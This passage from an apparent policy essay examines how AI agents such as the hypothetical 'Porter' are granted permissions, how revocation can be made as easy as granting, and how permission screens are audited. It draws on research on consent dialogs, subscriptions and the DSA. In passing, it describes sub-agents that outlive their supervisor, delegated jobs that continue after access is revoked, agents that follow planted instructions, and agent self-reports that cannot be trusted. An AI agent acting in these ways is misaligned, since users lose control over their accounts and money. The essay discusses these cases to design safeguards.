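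*On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (Toth, Bielova and Roca, 2022) examines how suppliers of consent dialogs treat the websites that hire them. The researchers installed ten services from five suppliers on empty websites and recorded each step. They chose the version for EU law whenever a supplier offered one, yet the default dialogs often broke that law. Some dialogs included hundreds of advertising companies that were hard for a website owner to remove. The suppliers also steered owners towards paid plans, in some cases with scanning tools that played on the owners' fear of breaking the law.

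Suppliers have had little to do with the improvement in consent dialogs since then. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites. Among those with a consent dialog, the share that met their test rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The test centres on a "reject all" button. Most of the change came from website owners, and compliance was higher in countries with more active regulators. Suppliers still differed widely, with a reject button on 55.16% of pages using Cookiebot but only 13.39% of those using Cookies Consent. The archives missed many dialogs, so the percentages are rough. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which has an interest in showing that regulation works, but that interest doesn't affect the finding about suppliers.

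*When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) suggests that suppliers adapt their designs to each region's rules. The evidence for this is weak, because the paper's text attributes highlighted "accept" buttons to two suppliers, while one of its tables reports no such buttons anywhere.

Specialist suppliers have some advantages. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that 43 of 56 websites with a supplier (77%) let visitors withdraw consent in a compliant way, compared with 32 of 105 without one (30.5%). Website owners who pay for a supplier may care more about the law, but a specialist can also build a feature once and give it to every customer.

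An intermediary for agents would face the same pressure if vendors could choose it. Suppose ten intermediaries host permission pages, and 60% of people on one of them let the agent send without asking them, compared with 45% on the others. Vendors would move to the host with the higher rate, and the more neutral hosts would lose business. Fixed wording and layout would remove most of this advantage. The rules could also let users choose the host, or have a regulator assign one and fund it through a flat fee that doesn't depend on how many people say yes.

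### Hosts that favour themselves

The operating system is more independent of vendors, but its maker may compete with them. Since releasing iOS 14.5 in 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to show a standard prompt before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple sets the buttons and most of the wording. The prompt had a large effect, and Baumeister and colleagues note that Facebook expected it to reduce sales by about $10 billion in one year.

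France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt in March 2025. It objected that people could block tracking with one refusal but had to agree twice to allow it, because the prompt didn't meet the legal conditions for consent and apps had to add their own dialog. Apple had not originally asked for consent in the same way in its own apps. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. In February 2025, Germany's competition authority reached the preliminary view that Apple's definition of tracking covered data combined across companies but not data Apple combined from its own services. Italy also fined Apple, in December 2025. Apple responded that the prompt gives people a clear choice and that the same rules apply to every developer, including Apple.

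Both positions can be partly right, because a prompt can protect people from other companies and still favour the company that designed it. If Dana's phone maker sells an assistant that competes with Porter, the phone maker could word Porter's request as a warning and connect its own assistant during set-up.

The best response is to require the host's own agent to use the same page, with the same wording and expiry date. A regulator would also have to control the definitions, since Apple's critics objected as much to what counted as tracking as to the prompt itself. Australia's ban on additions to the bank's page would also help. None of this works if the host can give its own agent access without a request, so the rule has to cover access within a company as well as between companies.

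### Persuasion before the page

A vendor can influence Dana before she reaches the host's permission page. Porter might first show a screen that reads "Porter works best with everything connected. On the next page, choose 'Allow without asking'." By the time she sees the neutral page, she has already decided. Porter could also argue for that option in conversation days earlier.

Apple's guidelines for app developers address part of this problem. They forbid apps from rewarding users for agreeing or imitating the system's prompt. An app may show a screen before the prompt, but that screen can have only one button, which must lead to the real prompt. A similar rule for agents could let the vendor show one standard sentence, such as "To do this, Porter needs to request access to your mail." It would forbid promises, threats and instructions about which answer to choose. The host could enforce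 the rule by suspending Porter's registration, which would take effect faster than most fines.

A stricter ban would also create problems. Some of what vendors want to tell people is true and useful, and people who hear only about dangers may refuse access they would otherwise have been glad to give. In the United States, a ban on truthful statements could also conflict with the constitutional protection of commercial speech. A safer rule would let vendors explain what a permission is for anywhere except on the screen that leads to the host, and would otherwise ban only false claims, rewards and coaching. Vendors would still have some influence, particularly in chat.

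Because users of every agent see the same page, the vendor's remaining influence is easier to measure. A regulator could have a random half of Porter's new users skip its introductory screen and go straight to the host's page, then compare their answers with those of the other half. Someone would still have to read the screen to judge whether its persuasion is honest.

### Permissions beyond the host's reach

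The host can check what passes through it, but much of an agent's work doesn't. Once Porter has read a message, the mail provider can't see whether the vendor stores it, trains a model on it or passes it to another app. The provider also can't make Porter show Dana a plan before starting. Similarly, a host can't enforce a user's choice between manual approval and automatic review in Claude Code, because Anthropic's own software applies that choice. An operating system could keep Claude Code out of a folder, but it can't easily check whether a command inside a permitted folder is sensible.

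Agents that work through the person's browser also bypass the permission page. Perplexity's assistant, for example, shops on Amazon through the customer's own login, so Amazon receives no separate token recording what the customer allowed. The browser could host a permission page, but Perplexity makes both the browser and the assistant, so the vendor would still control the page.

The same problem arises when one company offers both the mailbox and the agent, as Google does with Gmail and Gemini. The company can promise to use the standard page, but it then hosts its own agent's permission request and checks its own compliance.

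Hosted pages do cover permission to open a door, which existing law largely misses. If Porter can open Dana's front door through a connected lock, the lock's maker can display the choice between "Ask me first" and "Open without asking". The maker can also keep the door locked until she answers, even if Porter's own settings allow it to open the door without asking.

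## Making permission as easy to revoke as to grant

Dana may later want to revoke some of Porter's permissions because it made a mistake or she has stopped using it. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but this rule applies only where a vendor relies on consent, and it doesn't define "easy".

According to *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024), European guidance measures how easy it is to revoke consent by the time it takes and the number of actions, such as clicks and swipes. The Dutch regulator expects revoking consent to take the same number of actions as giving it. People should also be able to revoke consent where they gave it, so an app can't make them send an email instead.

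### A measure of symmetry

For an agent, the count should start at the home screen and stop when access ends, which may be after a confirmation appears. The table uses invented figures to compare mail access in a poor version of Porter and a repaired one on five measures.

| Measure | What to count | Poor design: grant / revoke | Repaired design: grant / revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Taps, typed entries and forced waits | 2 / 15 | 2 / 2 |
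| Time | Median for test users who do both | 10 / 150 seconds | 10 / 12 seconds |
| Prominence | Screens to open before the control is visible | 0 / 6 | 0 / 1 |
| Wording | Whether the label names the result | "Connect mail" / "Manage data preferences" | "Connect mail" / "Disconnect mail" |
| Channels | Ways to do it, such as app, website or voice | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 |

In the poor design, revoking takes 7.5 times as many steps as granting (15 ÷ 2) and 15 times as long. Nine of the steps are in Porter's menus, and the other six are in the mail provider's settings, where Dana has to cancel a token that Porter left working. An inspector who stopped at Porter's confirmation would report a ratio of 4.5 and miss the worst fault. In the repaired design, the ratios are 1 for steps and 1.2 for time. The one extra screen is hard to avoid, because Porter can bring a request to Dana, but she has to find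 the control for revoking.

A vendor could also reach a ratio of 1 by making permission tedious to grant, so a rule would need to limit the number of steps to revoke a permission, to three for example. Bundles need separate treatment because, if one tap connects four accounts and each takes two taps to disconnect, disconnecting them all takes eight taps. Porter therefore needs a control that revokes everything at once, as well as one for each permission. The five measures shouldn't be averaged into a score, because an app's speed could then offset its lack of a way to revoke by voice.

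### What has to happen after the tap

When Dana disconnects her mail, Porter has work to do that she can't see:

1. It cancels both the access token and the refresh token with the mail provider.
2. It stops any task that is using her mail and deletes scheduled ones, such as a Monday summary.
3. It notifies every other service and agent to which it passed part of the permission, and cancels their tokens too.
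4. It has each service reject late actions that still rely on the old permission.
5. It cancels purchases that haven't gone through and lists those that have.
6. It deletes the mail it has stored, unless it has another lawful reason to keep some.
7. It shows Dana what has stopped and what it couldn't confirm.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar standard that covers credentials, pending tasks and stored data. It adds that people should be able to dismiss an agent without closing the account it used.

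The third step is the hardest. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" when agents pass permissions on to other agents. Some systems let an agent create a token with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the service that issued the original, so cancelling the original may not cancel the sub-agent's token. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has stopped, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

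A standard called Shared Signals lets services notify each other of a revocation almost immediately, but only if they have adopted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also suggests limiting how many operations a token allows. If Porter's helper may send only three messages, at most three unwanted messages can go out before Dana's revocation takes effect.

Even a perfectly symmetrical button can leave access in place. Say that at noon Porter reserves a hotel room and leaves a job with a booking agent to confirm it at six. At one o'clock Dana revokes the permission with two taps. Porter cancels its task, revokes its token and shuts down, and at six the booking agent confirms the room. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, analyse a sequence much like this one and explain why none of the usual signs of success is enough:

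| Sign of success | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It received the request or tried to act on it | The work may finish anyway |
| The agent's program has ended | One program has stopped | Queued jobs and other agents carry on |
| The token no longer works | Nobody can use that token | Tokens derived from it and jobs already accepted remain |

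One proposed remedy is to record when a permission is revoked, stop issuing new permissions based on it, and have every service block later actions that depend on it. In tests, a job scheduled before the revocation went through in all three runs without this block and in none of the four runs with it. These were small simulations with no real services, so they show that the method can work, but not that mail providers and shops would adopt it.

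The method also protects other people's permissions. If Dana's sister has separately authorised the same booking agent, it can keep working for her but can no longer use Dana's permission. The system reports the revocation as finished, not finished or unknown, and never treats a missing reply as success. Porter could copy this by showing "Access ended", "One job still running" or "The booking service hasn't answered".

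With current agents, permission is still harder to revoke than to grant. When Michael and Roesner tried to revoke Cowork's access to a folder, the only permanent methods they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. Of the six proposed systems that clearly let users change or revoke permissions, two allow it only between sessions, which doesn't help much when an agent runs for hours.

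### What websites do when people revoke

The best measurements come from research on cookie consent. Between March and June 2024, Kancherla and colleagues tried to revoke consent on 158 of the world's most visited websites. On 82, the control for doing so was at most one step away. Another 35 put it inside a privacy or cookie policy, and 32 sent people elsewhere, for example to their browser settings or an email address. The remaining nine offered no way to revoke consent, though only four stored advertising or analytics cookies. Only eight of the 158 websites had a permanently visible icon, which earlier research found easier to recognise than a link at the foot of the page.

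The results were worse after visitors revoked consent. Advertising or analytics cookies remained on 69 of the 120 websites (57.5%) where the researchers could revoke consent within the same interface. On 101 of 136 websites that use the advertising industry's standard consent record, at least one outside company received the visitor's consent but not the later withdrawal, and 45 websites did not pass the withdrawal to any of the companies the researchers detected. On cisco.com and two other websites, revoking consent added a purpose to the record.

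These failure rates are approximate. Software sorted the cookies by purpose and will have misjudged some, and a website may notify a company directly, which a browser can't detect. Still, measurement error alone can't explain why so many websites with an acceptable revocation button fail to carry out the revocation. A regulator that only counted the clicks needed to revoke permission would approve many websites that keep tracking people.

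A mail provider can reject a cancelled token whatever Porter's vendor does, which makes an agent's permission easier to revoke. But cancelling the token doesn't delete the copies of mail the vendor already has, and it may not end any permissions the vendor has passed on.

### What subscription rules have achieved

Subscription companies have long made it harder to leave than to join. Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2023) posed as customers in Germany, the Netherlands, the UK, Texas and California for *Staying at the Roach Motel*, and subscribed to up to ten news websites for each. They found obstacles to cancelling in every jurisdiction, such as having to phone a representative or type out a phrase. They also report that Amazon agreed in July 2022 to let European customers leave Prime in two clicks, after complaints from consumer groups. Americans didn't get the same option until April 2023,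 so the obstacle wasn't technical.

The FTC tried to end such practices with its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply in full. The court objected that the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis, so the ruling doesn't mean that it is unlawful to require cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A rule from 1973 survives, but it is so narrow that FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it covered only 25 sellers, according to the agency's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). ROSCA also still requires a simple way to stop recurring charges online.

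That document, published in March 2026, restarts the process. But according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the document contains no draft rule, and the FTC is asking whether a new rule is needed.

States and cities have moved faster. Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts about 30 states with their own click-to-cancel rules, and New York City's took effect on 1 October 2026. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up and to accept cancellations through every medium in which they accept sign-ups. Businesses may still make customers an offer to stay, as long as it doesn't obstruct the cancellation.

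The city's fines are low, from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third. The refund rule has more force, because a business must repay whatever it charged after the customer's first *attempt* to cancel. The rule covers subscriptions, so it would apply to Porter's monthly fee but not to its access to a mailbox. But the idea would suit permissions well. If the vendor had to pay for anything Porter bought after Dana first tried to revoke its permission to spend, the vendor would have a strong reason to make revocation quick and complete.

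It is still unclear whether these rules lead more people to cancel. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, estimated that New York City's rule would save residents up to $162.5 million a year, but it made that forecast in support of the proposal.

Since July 2022, Germany has required businesses that sell ongoing contracts online to provide a cancellation button. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, used the same software to check the same list of nearly 3,000 websites twice, and found a compliant button on 28% in November 2022 and 42% in June 2023 (*Ein Jahr Kündigungsbutton*, 2023). Staff rechecked all the apparent failures the first time but only 50 the second time, so the true increase may be somewhat larger. Even so, most of the websites were probably still breaking a simple, visible rule almost a year after it took effect, and the figures don't show whether anyone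 found it easier to cancel.

heise online's *BGH* reports that in May 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice extended the cancellation button requirement to contracts that the customer pays for once and that end automatically. The German experience suggests that a rule about revoking an agent's permissions needs regular automated checks from the start.

### People who never return to the settings

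A better revoke button does not help someone who has forgotten that the permission exists. Sheil and colleagues summarise a study by Einav and colleagues that used data from 23 million accounts to examine card payments for ten subscriptions. People were more likely to cancel in months when they received a replacement card. A new card can interrupt the payments, so the customer has to decide again whether to subscribe, and many evidently no longer wanted the service.

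An expiry date creates the same interruption by design. Imagine that 1,000 people let Porter read their mail and that, six months later, 300 of them haven't used the feature for at least 90 days. If 10% of those 300 find the control and revoke access, 270 unwanted permissions remain. If a better control doubles that share to 20%, 240 remain. A rule that ends access after 90 days without use removes all 300 without asking the other 700 people anything. The drawback is that people who use Porter rarely, such as for one holiday a year, have to connect it again.

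"Use" has to mean use by the person. Otherwise a weekly summary that nobody opens would keep Porter's access alive for years.

How long a permission should last depends on how much harm an agent could do with it. Permission to see when a user's calendar is free could reasonably last a year. Permission to spend might end after a month or ten purchases, and permission to open the front door for a delivery should end once the delivery is made.

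Reminders are gentler but weaker, since the Australian research on bank data found that people would probably ignore them. New York City requires a reminder, with cancellation instructions, 15 to 45 days before the deadline for cancelling certain long subscriptions. A reminder from Porter would be more useful if it reported what Porter had done and let Dana act on it at once: "Porter read 212 messages this month and sent none. Keep its permission to send?" Reminders are probably enough for permissions that can do little harm, but riskier permissions need an expiry date.

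Renewal gives the vendor another screen for steering people, and a bright "Renew everything" button could undo much of the benefit. A narrower renewal would offer only the permissions Dana had used since the last renewal and let the rest lapse unless she added them back. In the example above, Dana would be offered the chance to renew Porter's permission to read mail, and its permission to send mail would lapse.

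Vendors may also gain from expiry dates. Sheil and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which some of a news website's contracts renewed automatically and others expired. People anticipated their own inattention and avoided the contracts that renewed. Similarly, some people who hesitate to connect a mailbox to an agent might agree if they knew the access would end automatically.

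### Tasks cut off midway

Instant revocation can also cause harm. If Dana cuts off Porter's access after it has cancelled her old train ticket but before it has bought the new one, she is left without a ticket.

A pause button handles most such cases. It stops Porter from starting anything new and shows Dana what is unfinished: "Your old ticket is cancelled. Buy the new one for €48, or stop here?" If she lets Porter finish, the permission should cover only that purchase and end within minutes.

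A pause option must not replace revocation. A vendor could make "Pause" large and bury "Disconnect", and people who meant to disconnect would only pause, leaving the agent's access tokens in place. One safeguard is to turn any pause into a full revocation if the user doesn't resume within a day. "Stop now" must also be available at all times, so that users can interrupt an agent that is following a stranger's planted instructions before it finishes its task.

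### Refusing, narrowing and raising permissions

Refusing permission should be as easy as granting it, as French and Californian regulators already hold for cookies. Narrowing a permission later should be at least as easy as granting it. If Dana can move Porter from "Ask me first" to "Never ask" with one tap, she should be able to switch back with one tap.

Expanding an agent's permissions can reasonably take more effort than reducing them, because a mistaken expansion may lose money or destroy records, while a mistaken reduction usually means only that the agent asks a few extra questions. The extra effort should stay small, though, because people who find each expansion tedious may grant every permission at once to avoid repeating the process.

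A few permissions need a warning because removing them is dangerous. If Porter locks the front door every night, Dana should see one plain sentence saying so before she disconnects Porter, but she shouldn't need to take extra steps.

Claude Code makes it easy to lower the agent's autonomy within a session, but command-line users have to edit a configuration file to make manual approval permanent. An "Always start in manual mode" option beside the session switch would fix this.

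## Auditing permission screens

Rules about permission screens are worth little unless someone checks whether vendors follow them, as poor compliance with Germany's cancellation button rule shows. A missing button is easy to spot, but an auditor of an AI agent also has to find out how much its screens change people's decisions and whether the agent then does what they chose.

### The procedure

An auditor who examines Porter would work in this order:

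1. List every route by which people grant, raise or revoke a permission. Besides the set-up screens, these include approval prompts, settings menus, the mail provider's OAuth page and requests that Porter makes in chat.
2. Record each route on video, with the date and software version, on different devices, in different countries, and with free, paid and company-managed accounts.
3. Score the recordings against a fixed list of signs, such as preselected full access, and compare the effort of granting with that of revoking. Two people should score separately before they compare notes.
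4. Show the vendor's screen and a neutral screen to randomly chosen groups, and compare what they grant.
5. Read the records of the vendor's own experiments with these screens.
6. Choose a setting, give Porter tasks that it can't finish within that setting without asking, and check what it does.
7. Repeat the affected steps whenever an update changes a screen, a default or the meaning of a label.

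An audit of twelve routes on four kinds of device, in three countries and with three types of account, requires 432 recordings. Leaving out devices is risky because, as Gunawan points out, manipulative design can differ between a company's app and its mobile website.

A fixed list will miss designs nobody has thought of yet. For those, Gunawan describes eight factors that help explain why a design undermines people's control, including how it presents the options, whether an option is available and how much effort it takes to choose one.

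A list also can't show which designs matter. In the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023), mystery shoppers found at least one manipulative design on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Regulators can't pursue all of these companies, so they need to know which screens change many decisions.

To check whether Porter obeys a setting, the auditor should use the mail provider's log of Porter's actions, not Porter's own summary. The setting's label isn't enough either, as Claude's "Needs approval" setting showed. Even if Porter never breaks the setting in 100 tasks, its true violation rate could be as high as 3%. For permission to spend money, 1,000 tasks would be a better test, because finding no violations would lower that limit to 0.3%.

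### How much the screen changes what people grant

The central measure, which can be called the steering gap, is the share of people who grant broad permission on the vendor's screen minus the share who grant it on a neutral screen. The auditor has to define "broad" before the test, for example as letting the agent send mail or spend money without asking.

Suppose 928 of 1,600 people (58%) grant broad permission on Porter's screen, while 800 of another 1,600 (50%) do so on the neutral screen. The steering gap is eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11.

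The number of people needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. By the usual convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). If *p* is the share on the vendor's screen and *q* the share on the neutral one, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

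people. This gives:

| Vendor's screen | Neutral screen | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 50% | 9,800 |
| 85% | 80% | 900 |

Halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A vendor could exploit this by commissioning a small test. With 100 people per group, the test would miss a real difference between 60% and 50% about 70% of the time, and the vendor could truthfully announce that it found no significant effect. Auditors should therefore publish the confidence interval as well as the verdict.

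Testing more screens raises the chance of flagging a harmless one. If an auditor tests ten harmless screens at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Retesting flagged screens on new people removes most false alarms.

Each person should see only one version of the screen, because a version that steers people can affect their answers to a later, neutral one. The auditor should also count everyone who reaches the screen, including people who give up, because otherwise a screen that drives cautious people away would appear to persuade them.

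An average effect can hide a larger effect on some groups, such as the less educated participants in Luguri and Strahilevitz's price experiment. An auditor who wants separate results for a group needs a full-sized sample of that group.

The best participants are real new users, whom the vendor's software assigns to a screen at random. Paid volunteers with a fake mailbox have less to lose, so they may grant more permissions on both screens. Auditors can still use their answers to find out whether a design steers people, but the answers are a poor guide to how many real users it affects.

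### Whether people can say what they granted

The auditor should ask users a few questions about their choice right after they make it. Can Porter send a message without showing it to you? Can it read mail from last year? What is the most it can spend before it asks for approval? Each question needs a "don't know" option, and at least one should be open-ended, because someone who guesses at three yes-or-no questions has a one-in-eight chance of getting them all right.

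Suppose in the example that 418 of the 928 people who granted broad permission on Porter's screen answer correctly, compared with 600 of the 800 on the neutral screen. Porter's screen then produced 128 more grants overall, but 182 fewer from people who knew what they had agreed to. The vendor could hardly argue that the extra grants came from a better explanation.

Poor answers don't prove manipulation. If people do equally badly on both screens, the permission itself may be hard to explain, or they may trust the vendor and not care about the details. The vendor should then rewrite the explanation and test it again, especially if the permission covers money or deletion.

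### How well an AI auditor works

AI agents could do much of the recording and scoring. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand ran the most relevant test, reported in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. They examined 456 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for designs that make it harder for Californians to request the data a broker holds about them, which they have a right to see.

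People first examined 100 of the websites by hand. Then an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 went through the same steps, looked for eight kinds of manipulative design, and recorded screenshots, web addresses and its reasons. It did not submit any requests.

The agent gave the right answer in 70.8% of cases when it had only definitions, where a case is one design on one website. Telling it to act as an expert auditor made it report more designs but also raise more false alarms. Worked examples helped most, and accuracy reached 86.7% when they were combined with step-by-step reasoning.

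That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each design was present on only about a third of the websites on average, so an auditor that never reported anything would have been right about 68% of the time. The best version found 74.4% of the designs that people had identified, and 88% of its reports were correct. Some of the worked examples came from the same 100 websites, which probably inflated the results.

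The agent's performance also varied by design. The last column below gives a likely equivalent in Porter.

| Design | Share found | Reports that were correct | Equivalent in Porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting visual emphasis | 100% | 84% | A bright "Always allow" button |
| Unnecessary steps | 91% | 95% | Extra taps to refuse |
| Instructions scattered over several pages | 73% | 62% | Revocation controls in three menus |
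| Hidden information | 41% | 85% | "Ask me first" behind "More options" |

The agent was therefore worst at finding hidden information, and hiding an option is one of the designs most likely to steer people on a permission screen. A regulator would be unwise to clear Porter just because an AI auditor found nothing.

The accuracy figures also leave out websites where the agent didn't finish. It completed 87% of the first 100 and 79% of the rest, although the software flagged 95% and 89% as successful. If the unfinished websites among the first 100 had as many manipulative designs on average as the finished ones, the agent found only about 65% of the total. About half of the failures came from crashes, timeouts and similar faults, or from security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. In most of the others, the agent couldn't find the request form, open all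 its fields or read a document.

Sun and colleagues audited each website only once, so the method's repeatability is unknown. They warn that repeated runs may give different answers. An auditor could run the agent three times on each screen and have a person decide wherever the results differ.

People also disagree with each other. Two researchers who independently judged the same 20 websites had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 52%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, their score on another 20 websites was 74%. Auditors of permission screens will probably need similar practice before their scores are reliable.

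The strongest argument for automation is its low cost. The agent cost about $0.52 per website, and at that price all 432 recordings of Porter would cost about $225. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to find suspicious cases and leaving borderline ones to people, which seems right. Newer models would probably complete more of the work, unless vendors block them. A regulator could require vendors to allow auditing software, but a vendor might then show it better screens than customers see, so the auditor also needs some unannounced accounts.

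### What the vendor already knows

A vendor that tests its screens on users has often measured part of the steering gap already. Its records of A/B tests, in which random groups of users see different versions of a screen, could show how many people granted broad permission on each version. An auditor should ask for every version tested in the past two years, how many people saw it, what they chose, and why the vendor kept or dropped it.

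Suppose Porter's records show that 52% of 40,000 people granted broad permission on one version of the screen and 61% of another 40,000 did on a second, and that the vendor kept the second without ever measuring whether people understood it. The records would show that the vendor knew how much the design affected people's choices, though they wouldn't prove that anyone meant to manipulate users. They would also give a far more precise estimate of that effect than a new test with paid volunteers.

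If both versions of the screen steered people, the nine-point difference between them doesn't show how either compares with a neutral screen. The auditor still has to run that comparison or have the vendor run it. A vendor might also stop keeping records that could embarrass it, so regulators have to require vendors to keep them before any auditor asks to see them.

EU law gives some outsiders a route to such data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, authorities and researchers vetted by regulators can request data from the largest platforms and search engines, as van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*. An article on Tech Policy Press noted that the draft of the detailed rules mentioned A/B tests, and predicted that platforms would resist, citing privacy or intellectual property.

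Researchers have been able to apply for access to platform data since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). But the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) state that this access is only for research on systemic risks in the EU, meaning risks to society such as the spread of illegal content. To get Porter's records, a researcher would need Porter to be large enough for the rule to apply and would have to argue that its permission screens create such a risk. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder researchers.

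### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Can test real users and see every version | Chooses what to test and what to publish |
| A firm the vendor pays | Can see internal records without being part of the company | Can lose the client by being critical |
| A regulator | Can demand records and order changes | Has few staff for products that change weekly |
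| Researchers with legal access | Have no client to please | Depend on narrow legal rights and slow approvals |

The EU has tested the second arrangement on a large scale through the Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. They pay for it themselves, as Google (2025) notes in a report on its own audit. For platforms, the audit covers Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces.

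Reported audit results are improving. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions on Article 25 fell from about 26% in the first round to 5%, or one platform, in the second. Half of the second-round opinions were positive, 30% were positive with comments, and in 15% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion. In their comments, auditors often recommended better documentation and internal controls.

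Those figures can't show whether people now face fairer screens, because companies may have improved only their paperwork. KPMG, which sells these audits itself, found that auditors were inconsistent in disclosing how they had tested.

The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) give reason to doubt that auditors would test permission screens thoroughly. Holznagel read most of the audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found little sign that auditors had tested the interfaces ambitiously. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. It used the text of the law as its criteria, supplemented by Facebook's own definitions where they existed. An auditor of an AI agent who worked this way could let the vendor define a "clear choice" and then confirm that the agent offered one.

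Ernst & Young also reached no conclusion on whether Facebook complied with the ban on manipulative design, because the European Commission was already investigating it. The firm argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that the law makes no exception for ongoing investigations, and that an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a problem.

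A company can also replace a critical auditor. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) describes how the consultancy FTI gave the social network X negative opinions on how it managed risks to society. X declined to follow the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly. But a regulator should worry that X chose the new auditor.

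Paid auditors can be firm with the companies they audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the third round of audits, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce the site-wide age checks that EU officials wanted, so even an honest audit needs a regulator to act on it.

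For agents, it would be better for the regulator to choose the audit firm and collect a flat fee from the vendor. The vendor couldn't dismiss the firm during its fixed term. The firm would publish its neutral screen, its counts and the questions it asked, and it couldn't skip a subject because of an investigation. Each year, the regulator would repeat a few randomly chosen audits itself to check whether the firms are too lenient.

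### Whether ChatGPT's audit will cover its permission screens

ChatGPT, a widely used agent, will soon fall under the audit duty. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The audit may still miss permission screens. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, on the basis of its search function, whereas Article 25 applies to online platforms. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. OpenAI must also assess the risks from "related systems", which they think could include chat. That assessment might cover a permission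 screen that endangers users' well-being or fundamental rights on a large scale, but probably not one that merely leads people to share a calendar.

### Screens that change weekly or differ between people

A yearly audit describes screens that the vendor may have replaced long before anyone reads the report. If the screens are personalised, the auditor may also never see the version that steers people most. If Porter shows a version to 5% of new users at random, an auditor needs 59 new accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a version shown to 1%, the auditor needs 299. If Porter selects people by age or past behaviour, new test accounts may never see it.

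Regulators could require vendors to archive every version of a permission screen, with the dates it was used, the rules for who saw it and the number of people who did. Auditors would check the archive against recordings from accounts opened without the vendor's knowledge. Any screen that appears in a recording but not in the archive would be a breach, regardless of its design.

A permanent comparison group would also measure the effect. The vendor would show the neutral screen to a random 1% of new users. If 200,000 people join Porter each month, 2,000 of them see the neutral screen, which is enough to estimate the steering gap to within about two percentage points every month. The comparison would continue however often the vendor redesigned its own screen. Because assignment is random, it would also work for personalised screens.

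The vendor would have to leave the comparison group alone afterwards. If Porter kept offering them more autonomy in chat, their permissions would soon resemble everyone else's. The auditor should therefore record the group's permissions on the day they choose them and again a month later, and check that nobody in the group received special offers.

### Arguments over what is neutral

Vendors will object that the auditor's neutral screen is biased towards caution. Sometimes they will be right, because a long warning beside one option can steer people as effectively as a bright button.

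The simplest way to handle disagreement over what counts as a neutral screen is to test several. The vendor, a consumer group and the auditor could each write one, following the same rules on equal prominence and effort. All three would have to settle the wording before anyone saw results. If 53%, 47% and 50% of people granted broad permission on these screens and 58% did on Porter's own, the steering gap would be between five and 11 points before allowing for sampling error. The parties could still disagree about the wording, but not about whether Porter's screen raised the figure. If the gap was positive against one neutral screen and negative against another, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive.

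Some people have no settled view at set-up, so it would help to ask everyone in both groups to choose again on a neutral screen after a month of use. If many more people in the vendor's group than in the neutral group then narrow their permissions, the vendor's screen probably led them to grant more than they wanted.

### High grant rates after a clean inspection

A vendor can pass every item on the list even when most people grant broad permission. People often have good reason to grant it. Those who install Porter to run their calendar, for example, will usually let it edit the calendar. If 88% allow this on the vendor's screen and 87% on a neutral one, and nearly all of them can say what they allowed, the auditor has no reason to object.

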